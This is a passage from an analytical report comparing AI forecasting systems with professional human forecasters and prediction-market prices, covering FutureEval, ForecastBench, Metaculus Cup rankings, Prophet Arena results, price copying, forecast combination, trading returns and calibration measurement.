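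Small contests are much better at ruling out a large gap than a small one, and large gaps are probably what matter to someone who wants forecasts on thousands of questions. The bots' average score across the two 2026 seasons, weighted by precision, is about −1.0, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. A score of −4 corresponds to a bot team giving 77% when the pros give 80%. Few decisions would change because of that difference, and a panel of ten pros could never cover as many questions as the bots.

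This bound applies to the average across short-term questions like those Metaculus writes. The bots could still be considerably worse on some subjects and better on others. The bound also applies to the median of ten bots that had performed well on about 200 other questions that season.

### Why not pool all the bots?

Metaculus's community prediction combines the forecasts of everyone who takes part, and it has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. Pooling every bot has not worked as well. In summer 2026, the ten selected bots scored −0.26 against the pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The lower score is like saying 71% when the pros say 80%, and is about the same as the selected teams' scores in 2024.

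In spring, pooling also stopped helping beyond ten bots. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the pro team, and small teams of bots scored about −2. Weak bots often run on the same models with similar prompts, so they probably share mistakes that taking the median can't remove. Human volunteers are more varied, and they choose which questions to answer, presumably skipping many that they know nothing about.

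An operator therefore has to know which forecasters are good. Metaculus could find out because, each season, the same bots competed on equal terms on a couple of hundred settled questions that the pros did not answer. Nobody can select bots this way on a subject where no questions have settled.

### ForecastBench

Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to continue the comparison with people without hiring them every season. Half of its questions are dataset questions, the template questions written from public data. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and forecasters see the current market price or crowd forecast when they answer them. The human forecasts come from the panel of 39 superforecasters described earlier, who answered their questions once, in July 2024.

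The newest models and the superforecasters have answered no questions in common, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. Suppose an older model scored 0.15 on the 2024 questions, where the superforecasters scored 0.09, and 0.12 on some 2026 questions, where a new model scored 0.07. The new model has the better raw score, but the superforecasters beat the older model by 0.06 and the new model beat it by 0.05, so the superforecasters are slightly ahead after adjustment. The institute's statistical model makes this kind of comparison across many forecasters and questions at once.

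The method works as long as the older model, which links the two periods, forecasts equally well in both. If it knew less about current events in 2026 than it did in 2024, it would do worse on the later questions even if they were no harder. The questions would then look harder than they were, and the comparison would overrate the new model. The longer the human answers stay fixed, the more the result depends on links of this kind.

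Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (January 2026) that the best submissions trailed the superforecasters by 0.017, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. They projected parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. They expected parity by June on dataset questions and by August on market questions.

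AI systems reached parity a little earlier than that. They matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had likely reached parity overall. The best, from the company Cassi, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers this more impressive than the dataset result, because programs are well suited to looking up data and working out base rates, while many market questions are about one-off events.

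The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters:

| System | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI (two submissions) | 0.15 and 0.16 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.41 means that two equally good forecasters would show a gap at least this large 41% of the time, so there is hardly any evidence that Cassi's system is behind. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind are too high to demonstrate a gap but low enough that a modest one is likely. All four are "statistically indistinguishable", but that is a stronger endorsement of Cassi than of the others.

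The institute cautioned that its extrapolation from the 2024 panel grows less reliable over time and that results may shift as more questions settle. It also noted that many of the intervals overlap, which suggests parity more than superiority.

### The frozen panel

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the announcement mainly for using an old human baseline. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment regards discussion and updating as essential to how superforecasters work, and cites trials from the original tournament in which teams beat individuals. It also objects to the questions. For example, "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?" counts as a market question, though it can be resolved with a sports database and is not the sort of question clients bring to Good Judgment.

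Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to play down language models, but its complaint about the baseline is correct and has some independent support. *The Copier Line*, an August 2026 analysis of the benchmark, notes that the superforecasters' adjusted score has not changed since July 2024, yet their ForecastBench index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the index's reference value rose. A reader comparing the index across dates could wrongly conclude that the superforecasters had got worse, even though they had made no new forecasts.

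Superforecasters had raised similar doubts in a survey the institute published in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one saying that developers submit systems so often that one would eventually beat the benchmark by chance. The median superforecaster in the survey expected AI to beat it by 2028, earlier than the experts (2030) or the public (2033), but many superforecasters thought this would not mean much. Superforecasters clearly led on market questions at the time, but five months later Cassi's system ranked above them on those questions.

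The institute had already conceded in the July announcement that its extrapolation was weak, and it promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results from that round seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment predicts that another one-off round would only "reset the clock" and proposes a continuing contest instead, with regular updates and questions from public and private decision-makers.

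FutureEval already meets part of this objection. Its pros make new forecasts for every question, can discuss them, and had three days for each question in spring 2026. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and said that the pros had won every season "by a large margin". That was a fair summary of 2024 and 2025, apart from one season in which the interval just included zero, but not of the two seasons of 2026. Since a human team that made new forecasts and worked together also failed to clearly beat the bots in 2026, the frozen baseline is unlikely to be the only reason for the parity on ForecastBench.

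Good Judgment's point about questions is harder to answer. Metaculus's questions are short-term, and the data-heavy half of ForecastBench consists of series that somebody already tracks. The two contests therefore provide little evidence on questions with sparse data and horizons of several years. The AIA Forecaster's backtest used the same 2024 panel, so it provides little evidence on them either.

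### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, human or bot. Astral Codex Ten calls it the World Cup of forecasting. Each season has about fifty or sixty questions. The Cup gets far more press coverage than FutureEval because it has a winner.

| Season | Best results for bots |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Metaculus's own bot, running on OpenAI's o1, came 25th |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic's bot came 8th of 549 |
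| Spring 2026 | Preseen's bot came 3rd, behind two people |
| Summer 2026, on 20 August | The bot laertes was 1st, and bots held five of the top ten places |

In July, Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup and a 95% chance of winning a Cup before 2030. On 20 August, laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the human forecaster benshindel on 621. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the standings to exhibition results and does not think they prove that bots are as good as people. *The Economist* reported in a headline on 16 September that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters. Alexander cited the article in November when he wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

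Several features of the Cup make bots look better against people. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), a repost of a news article on the summer 2025 Cup, reports these cautions from Ben Wilson, the Metaculus engineer who runs its comparisons of AI and people. Most contestants are amateurs, and some of them forecast on only a handful of questions. Contestants earn points for coverage as well as accuracy, and a program can easily forecast on every question.

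Metaculus's own simple bots illustrate the problem. In the spring 2026 Cup, the best of them ranked 33rd out of 1,130, which puts it in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and among those it was also 33rd, in the lower half. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives both rankings for three Cups:

| Cup | Rank among all entrants | Rank among frequent forecasters |
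|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The same bot can therefore rank as elite or below average, depending on whom it is compared with. Rankings also change a lot with so few questions. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the people and two of the bots in the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

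A bot that leads the Cup has beaten many part-time human forecasters and a few very good ones. FutureEval is better evidence on whether bots can match the best professionals, and the professionals were still slightly ahead there in the summer. Bots may already lead in finance. Preseen's bot took first place, ahead of every human, in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest on financial questions. Alexander guessed in July that the best bots were very slightly better than people in finance and very slightly worse elsewhere. The spring FutureEval results roughly fit this guess, with bots ahead on numeric questions and behind on the rest.

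### People with assistants

Human forecasters can also improve with AI help. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six questions with access to a language model. One group's assistant was instructed to give good forecasting advice in the style of a superforecaster, and another's was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that would not give numerical forecasts.

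Both groups with the stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Excluding one question that produced extreme answers, the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the deliberately bad one. The surprising gain from the bad assistant may have come from people using the useful facts in the conversation and discounting the overconfident numbers, or from talking through the question, which may help whatever the assistant says.

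The gain was measured on only six questions with participants who were not professionals, so its size may not carry over to Metaculus's pros. Still, human accuracy is not a fixed benchmark. The pros in FutureEval may use AI tools, so the 2026 parity is with people who have that help. De Neufville says top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis.

A service that covers thousands of questions depends on how well the program forecasts unassisted, since no person will be there to consult it. A close contest between bots and assisted pros is good news for such a service, because it means the human contribution, which accounts for most of the cost, added little accuracy on these questions.

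### How much better could anyone be?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who are sceptical of near-term superintelligence, argue that AI may not get much better at forecasting. In a passage that Alexander quotes, they say that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", meaning that much of the error comes from chance in the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events like elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

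The Brier score makes the argument precise. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term. On an event with an 80% chance, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.16, and one who says 70% has an expected score of 0.17, only 0.01 worse.

The head-to-head score leads to the same conclusion. If the true chance is 80%, a perfect bot would beat the pros by an average of 2.6 points when they say 70% and 0.7 points when they say 75%. If the pros are typically within five or ten percentage points of the truth, even a perfect bot could not match the 20-point lead that the pros had in 2025.

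Alexander generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan but says he has never found a decisive refutation of this prediction. He proposes watching the trend. By his reading of Metaculus's data, models gain about 0.9 points a month, which would put them well past the best human forecasters by mid-2027 if the trend continues. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer after two.

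That may be too hopeful. The bot team's score rose by 1 point between spring and summer 2026, whereas the trend would have added 3.6 points in those four months. But the uncertainty on that change is about ±7 points, so it fits both a plateau and steady growth. Two years of FutureEval would provide about 600 questions with pros, which would narrow the interval to about ±1.5 points if the noise stayed at the spring's level. That is enough to detect a lead of 2.6 points but not a lead of 0.7, which would take about 2,600 questions. Kapoor and Narayanan also used the word "meaningfully", so a small but real lead might not count.

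One weakness in their argument is that the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. An election result that looks 80% likely to someone following the news might look 95% likely to someone who has read every local report. The first person's error is irreducible only for people with the same information. De Neufville makes a related point about his own work. People use judgement partly because full analysis would take too long, while a program can ground almost every part of a forecast in base rates and detailed research. If he is right, bots could pass the pros by gathering more evidence, even if their judgement is no better.

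The evidence for this is thin so far. The bots caught up with the pros very quickly, and the pros had days to do research that the bots did in minutes. If the bots were simply better informed, they should by now be clearly winning on questions where the evidence is public but scattered. FutureEval's yes-or-no questions include many of this kind, and the bots still trailed the pros by 2.5 points on them in spring 2026.

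## Comparisons with prediction-market prices

FutureEval can compare bots with professional forecasters on about a hundred questions a season, while prediction-market prices provide a free benchmark on thousands. These prices are hard to beat because traders profit from correcting them, so a forecaster has to know something that traders have missed or not acted on. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study in which Kalshi's prices beat professional forecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions.

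Nechepurenko and Shuvalov measure a forecaster's edge by subtracting its Brier score from the price's Brier score on the same questions. A forecaster that repeats the price has an edge of exactly zero. If an event's true chance is q, the price is b and the forecast is f, the expected edge is

(b − q)² − (f − q)²

A forecast has a better expected Brier score than the market price only when it is closer to the true probability. If the true probability is 60% and the price is 50%, a forecast of 65% improves on the price's expected score by 0.0075. If the price is 57%, the same forecast does worse than the price by 0.0016.

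By one calculation, a test needs about 350 settled forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02, and about 1,400 for an edge of 0.01. An edge of 0.02 is large, because even a perfect forecaster would have one only if prices were typically about 14 percentage points off.

### Copying the price

Entrants in ForecastBench's tournament see the market price or crowd forecast for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated that number. The correlation between its forecasts and the prices was 0.994, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. GPT-4.5 led all other language models on market questions at the time, including several newer ones.

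In August 2026, a forum user with the pseudonym Dominus worked out what pure copying would score. The post, *The Copier Line*, draws on 423,396 settled forecasts from the benchmark and gives scores on the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100 with higher scores being better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

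Someone who always answers 50% scores 50 on the index. A forecaster who gives 70% to every event that happens and 30% to every event that doesn't scores 70, so a score of 70 does not mean that 70% of the answers were right. Unlike the Brier score, the index rewards exaggerated probabilities when there is only one question, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in a correction in March 2026. The distortion is already small with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench averages over hundreds before taking the square root.

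These are the scores on market questions on 11 August 2026:

| Forecast | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Giving ForecastBench's own models the market price improved their scores by about 16 points, with gains in 29 of 30 paired runs. Even so, the models would have scored better on average by submitting the price unchanged than by adjusting it.

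Dominus also tested 527 entries one at a time and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. The test used the price on the day forecasts were due, although the post describes it as the price that entrants were given. The price in the prompt was ten days older and had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.077 for the newer one, so an entrant that copied it exactly would also have scored worse than the newer price. On the leaderboard, which allows a fairer comparison, 204 of 273 entries (75%) scored no better than 70.9, the score for copying the price they saw.

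No entry beat the price significantly after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, using a standard procedure that keeps the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both beat it significantly, by 0.022 and 0.017 in Brier score. Dominus thinks the uncorrected test is appropriate for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

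That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, whose lead is probably partly luck, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out its system for ranking high on largely the same questions. A true edge of 0.022 would also mean that more than a quarter of the price's Brier score was avoidable error, which seems like a lot.

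The institute's published rules support Dominus's method. Bastani and colleagues write that they judge a market question's difficulty by the Brier score of its price, that only tournament models see the price, and that the price is typically ten days old. Dominus's formula gives the superforecasters 75.58, and the leaderboard lists 75.6. Dominus's use of a pseudonym matters little here because the benchmark's data and scoring code are public.

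A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. One anonymous entry in the top 30 came within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts, but good independent research would often produce similar numbers, especially since half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

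### Questions without a price

A service that covers thousands of subjects will mostly handle questions that no market covers, so scores without the market price are the better guide to its accuracy. The Brier Index of 51.5 is barely better than always answering 50%, but it is for models working from memory, without the search tools and scaffold that an automated forecaster normally has. With search but no price, the AIA Forecaster's backtest score on market questions was equivalent to a Brier Index of 71.

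The leading systems lack a paired test with and without the market price. ForecastBench runs its own models both ways, but it has no such pairs for outside entries, and outside entrants do not publish their prompts. It is therefore unclear how well Cassi's system would do without a price. Bastani and colleagues also warn that a model with search tools may find the market by itself. A test of how well a forecaster will do on questions without a market should hide the price and block the market websites, as Alur and colleagues did.

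### Prophet Arena

Another live benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives every model the same research. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) took its events from Kalshi, adding 20 a day. An event such as the NBA championship contains one yes-or-no market for each team. The published results cover 72,136 markets across 1,367 events that settled before 11 October 2025. Sport made up 76% of the events, entertainment 8% and politics 7%.

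For each event, GPT-4o searches the web, and every model receives the same news and current Kalshi prices, so differences between models come from how they use the evidence. The models forecast several times, each time halfway between the previous forecast and the market's close, for example 16, 8, 4 and 2 days before it.

Yang and colleagues scored the forecasts in three ways. They averaged Brier scores within each event before averaging across events, so that an event with 50 markets counts no more than an event with two. Their calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency over ten bins. Bosse and colleagues squared the gaps, so the two papers' figures are not comparable. The third measure is the return from betting $1 on every market, on whichever side is better value by the model's forecast, with a return of 1 meaning the bets broke even. If a contract costs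 40 cents and the model's forecast is 50%, the dollar buys 2.5 contracts, which pay $2.50 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.88 |
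| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |

GPT-5's Brier score is better than the market price's by half the margin of error on either score. Yang and colleagues write that leading models consistently did better than the market on calibration and returns. The table supports the calibration claim, but Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned less than the market baseline, and GPT-5's lead in returns is within the margin of error. No model made money, but the betting rule is harsh because it forces a bet on every market, however small the model's disagreement with the price.

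A more accurate forecast can also earn a lower return. If an event has a true chance of 60% and contracts cost 50 cents, a forecast of 45% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 90% (0.26 against 0.33). But trading on the 45% forecast means buying "no" and losing 10 cents per contract on average, while trading on the 90% forecast means buying "yes" and gaining 10 cents.

Yang and colleagues then took 100 of the events and varied the information they gave the models. The models did best with both news and prices, and worst with neither. They did nearly as well with prices alone, and adding news mostly reduced the differences between models. News helped more in politics than in sport or entertainment.

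They also had a language model grade the reasoning behind each forecast on a five-point scale, and people who graded 170 of the forecasts mostly agreed with it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got the same grade for extracting evidence, but GPT-5 scored almost a point higher for combining it into a conclusion. When asked about past Kalshi events from before their training cutoffs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout answered that they recognised events in every category, but nearly all of their answers on weather and politics were wrong, so a base rate taken from such a model's memory needs checking.

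These results are more than a year old, and newer models have since joined the leaderboard. Lightning Rod says in *Prediction Market Betting* that its small model Foresight V3 ranks first, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. This is the company's claim about its own product, and a ranking of models does not show whether any of them beats the market price.

### Late news

The most important result from Prophet Arena for an unattended service is that several leading models had better Brier scores than the market far ahead of the deadline, but the market overtook them closer to it. Both became more accurate as the deadline approached, but the market improved faster. Yang and colleagues conclude that traders absorb breaking news more quickly than the models do. In sport, for example, trading can continue during the match, so the price follows the score. The main results exclude forecasts from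 the last three hours because those mostly measure access to fresh information.

Slow access to news can't be the whole explanation, because the models were given the current price, which already reflected what traders knew, and their forecasts often moved away from it. Most models gave lower probabilities than the market to outcomes that happened, and Llama 4 Scout's forecasts remained cautious even when the price was close to certainty. If a price of 97% is correct, forecasting 85% instead raises the expected Brier score by 0.014. Slow news and excess caution probably both contributed, but the published results do not separate their effects.

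Automated forecasts are therefore better described as "on demand" than "real-time." They can answer a new question in about five minutes, but keeping the answer current requires rerunning the forecast. A service that checks the news once a day will be half a day behind on average. Rerunning a forecast every five minutes would take 288 runs a day, or $288 a day for one question at $1 a run. The delay between updates hardly matters to someone reading about a charity or planning next quarter's orders, but it does to someone following an election count.

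### The Federal Reserve test

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared an automated forecaster, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's rate decisions. The comparison was a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls on training cutoffs to prevent leakage. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, summarised the results in its reply to the ForecastBench parity claim.

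The automated forecaster did about as well as the market, and its explanations suggest that it was again a case of copying prices, which this system had to look up. Before the April 2026 meeting it reported that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and a week before the September 2025 meeting it listed a futures tracker and Polymarket as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

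Superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than the futures markets on these decisions in 2024–2025, according to *Financial Times* figures in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper as finding that they also beat the market in 2023. Before the September 2025 meeting, they kept their probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the automated forecaster's dipped below 90%.

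The Fed did cut rates, but forecasting 100% is a risky way to beat a price of 92%. It improves the Brier score by 0.0064 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.154 if it doesn't, so one surprise would cancel 24 such gains. Forecasting 100% improves the expected score only if the true chance of a cut is above 96%. The Fed sets rates eight times a year, so the test covers about 14 decisions, which is too few to distinguish a skilled forecaster from one who was confident in a period without surprises.

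In Good Judgment's other example, futures prices overreacted to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, swinging towards the view that the Fed had finished raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that a system anchored to market trackers cannot resist such swings. That is true, but a builder can remove the trackers and see whether the forecasts improve. If prices sometimes overreact, fast reactions to news are also less valuable than they appear on Prophet Arena.

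### What a less accurate model can add

Combining a market price with a less accurate forecast can still beat the price alone, as it did for the AIA Forecaster. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested this on 4,974 settled questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Four open models forecast the same questions without seeing the existing forecasts. The best model had a Brier score of 0.095, 25% worse than the 0.076 of the existing forecasts after those were corrected for their past errors. Combining all the forecasts lowered the score to 0.073, an improvement of 3.35%.

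With an existing forecast g and one model's forecast f, the combination is

g + λ(f − g)

If the market says 70%, the model says 55% and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The best λ depends on how the disagreement (f − g) relates to the market's error (g − y), where y is the outcome:

λ = −average of (f − g)(g − y) ÷ average of (f − g)²

λ is positive when the model's estimates tend to be below the market price on questions where the market is too high, and above it where the market is too low. If the model's disagreements with the market are unrelated to the market's errors, λ is zero and the model adds nothing, even if its reasoning looks good.

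Tiwari and colleagues estimated separate weights for each source, using only questions that had already settled:

| Source of the existing forecast | Questions | Existing forecast | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| INFER, a forecasting crowd | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| ForecastBench crowd questions | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
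| Statistical models of US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 |
| Statistical models of share prices | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 |

The gain on Polymarket was close to zero. Across the markets and crowds, the weight on the models fell from 20% in the least active quarter of questions to 3% in the most active, so language models seem to help most where few people have traded or forecast. This is encouraging for wide coverage, because thin markets are far more common than busy ones.

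Showing the models the existing forecast roughly halved the improvement they could add to it, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. An operator who has a market price should therefore leave it out of the model's input and combine it with the model's forecast afterwards.

The models in this study were small by current standards and had no search tools, so a full automated forecaster might add more. But they made their forecasts after the events, which leaves some risk of leakage. A later set of 1,173 questions showed a gain of similar size, though the interval for that gain included zero. The method also needs a history of settled questions, and it leaves the existing forecast unchanged until it has 150.

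### Trading with real money

An automated forecaster that beats the market price should be able to make money. The main public test with real money is Prediction Arena, in which six leading models traded on their own for 57 days, according to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16% and 30.8% of their stakes, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%.

The same kind of trader would not be that much worse at forecasting on one exchange than on the other. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute the difference to other things that affect trading results, such as timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Trading profits and losses are therefore weak evidence of how good the forecasts were.

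Founders privately report much better results. At a conference in 2026, one told Alexander that his program had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he believes them. But nobody has published audited accounts, and founders whose programs lost money have little reason to bring it up at conferences. The percentages also mean little without knowing how long the record is and how large the bets were.

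The story of $35 growing to $2 million is more plausible than it sounds, mainly because the initial stake was so small. That growth takes nearly 16 doublings, or one every two weeks. The early doublings need little money from other traders, but the last one needs $1 million. Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again starting from $2 million, and the founder said no. His program had already taken the easiest profits, and competitors with similar programs were arriving.

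Low trading volume limits how much a forecasting program could earn on Polymarket. A program that accounted for a tenth of all trading in the median market and earned 10% on its stake would make about $35, so it would need roughly 28,000 such markets to make $1 million. Busy markets can absorb much larger bets, but the results of Tiwari and colleagues suggest that language models add the least information to the price in those markets.

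A small profit per market can cover the cost of a forecast. If a run costs $1, a $35 gain far exceeds it, so automated traders could make thin markets more accurate even if none of them earns much.

Trading profits are also limited evidence of accuracy across a wide range of questions, because a trader can choose which questions to bet on, while a forecasting service has to answer all of them. A program that forecasts 1,000 markets and bets only on the 50 where it finds a clear pricing mistake can make money even if its forecasts are worse than the market price on the other 950.

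### Markets as a shared reference

Alexander expects prediction markets to survive even if automated forecasters become more accurate than prices are today. He used to value markets for being both accurate and canonical, meaning that everyone can point to the same number. He argues that once anyone can get a good forecast from a program, accuracy will matter less and a common reference will matter more, because the programs will sometimes disagree. His example is two people whose programs disagree about whether JD Vance would be a good president. Such disagreements could arise because a company biases its forecaster, a government requires a bias, or the training data introduces one.

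The program that consistently wins money from the others in a prediction market is probably the one to trust, and people who don't want to rely on any single program can use the market price. He also expects cheap forecasting to fix the shortage of traders, with hundreds of programs betting on each question. Exchanges could then accept questions from the public, including very specific ones.

The idea is attractive for subjects that no market covers now, but someone has to pay for it. If 200 programs each spend $1 researching a question, they need combined expected winnings of at least $200 to break even. For 10,000 questions that comes to $2 million, about the same as paying a panel of superforecasters to answer them once. Sports fans who bet for fun can supply that money on popular questions. On a question about a regional water authority, whoever wants the answer would have to provide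 the money, and might prefer to pay for five forecasts and take the median.

Many of the hundreds of programs would run on the same few models, so their estimates would not be independent. A company's bias would carry over into every program built on its model.

Copying prices would weaken such a market further. A price is informative because traders contribute what they know from elsewhere, but the automated forecaster in the Federal Reserve test relied mostly on other prices. If most traders on an exchange did the same, the price would reflect the research of the few who didn't, and the rest would repeat it with too much confidence.

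## Calibration and consistency across many forecasts

A user with one forecast can read the reasoning behind it and decide whether to believe it, but nobody can do that for 10,000 forecasts a week. The user will probably sort them, set an alert for those above some threshold, and add up the probabilities to plan a budget. If 400 of the forecasts are at 5%, the budget will allow for 20 events. This works only if about 20 of those events happen and the forecasts on related questions are consistent with each other.

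A good average Brier score guarantees neither calibration nor consistency. Suppose that half of the events in a large set happen. A forecaster who answers 50% every time is calibrated and scores 0.25. A second forecaster sorts the events into two equal groups, in which 75% and 25% of the events happen, but forecasts 100% for the first group and 0% for the second. This forecaster is poorly calibrated but also scores 0.25, because a quarter of the answers are completely wrong.

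Splitting the score into calibration error, refinement and uncertainty shows how the two forecasters differ. The first has no calibration error and no refinement (also called discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones). The second has 0.0625 of each, which cancel in the score. Replacing its 100% forecasts with 75% and its 0% forecasts with 25% would remove the calibration error and improve its score to 0.1875. No such adjustment can improve the first forecaster's score, because its answers are all the same.

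### Measuring calibration

The usual method is to group forecasts of similar size and compare each group's mean forecast with the share of its events that happened. Plotting one against the other gives the calibration curve, which runs along the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, did this for five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 Kalshi questions from October and November 2025. The models received only the question and its rules. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5:

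| Forecast range | Questions | Mean forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| 10–20% | 32 | 15% | 19% |
| 20–30% | 42 | 25% | 33% |
| 30–40% | 31 | 36% | 35% |
| 40–50% | 36 | 44% | 33% |
| 50–60% | 34 | 57% | 35% |
| 60–70% | 29 | 64% | 72% |
| 70–80% | 24 | 75% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 16 | 85% | 69% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 70% |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps between the last two columns, with more weight on groups that contain more questions:

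ECE = sum over groups of (questions in group ÷ all questions) × |mean forecast − share that happened|

The expected calibration error (ECE) here is 0.120, or 12 percentage points. Some of that is noise, because 30 events rarely split exactly as forecast. A perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same 300 probabilities would have an ECE of about 0.06 on average. But chance is unlikely to explain the results at the ends of the table. Seven of the 36 events that Claude put at about 5% happened, and a calibrated forecaster would see at least that many less than one time in 200.

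Over the same groups, Claude's Brier score of 0.227 splits into a calibration error of 0.020, refinement of 0.034 and uncertainty of 0.241. Perfect recalibration would lower the score only to about 0.207. The larger problem is that Claude could barely tell likely events from unlikely ones, which is unsurprising because it could not look anything up.

The choice of groups also matters. *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, Metaculus's report on its third-quarter 2024 tournament, sorted the pros' forecasts into five groups of equal size. Equal sizes avoid nearly empty groups, but the lowest fifth may mix forecasts of 1% and 15%.

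### A misread scale

Nel found much worse calibration in the other four models and concluded that all five are systematically overconfident, and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. Nel's own counts undermine much of this:

| Model | ECE | Times it answered "no" | Times it put "yes" below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 |
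| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 |

The prompt told each model to answer yes or no and then to state its confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but stated a confidence below 50% only once. It was almost certainly stating its confidence in its own answer instead, so a "no" with 90% meant a 10% chance of yes, but the scoring treated it as a 90% chance of yes.

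On that reading, GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time, so it was still overconfident by about 15 points, compared with less than 5 for Claude. A weaker form of the claim about reasoning might still hold, but comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of reasoning. An unattended service could easily make the same mistake and reverse thousands of forecasts. Asking the model for both an answer and a probability, and flagging any pair that disagrees, would catch most cases.

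### Overconfidence and hedging

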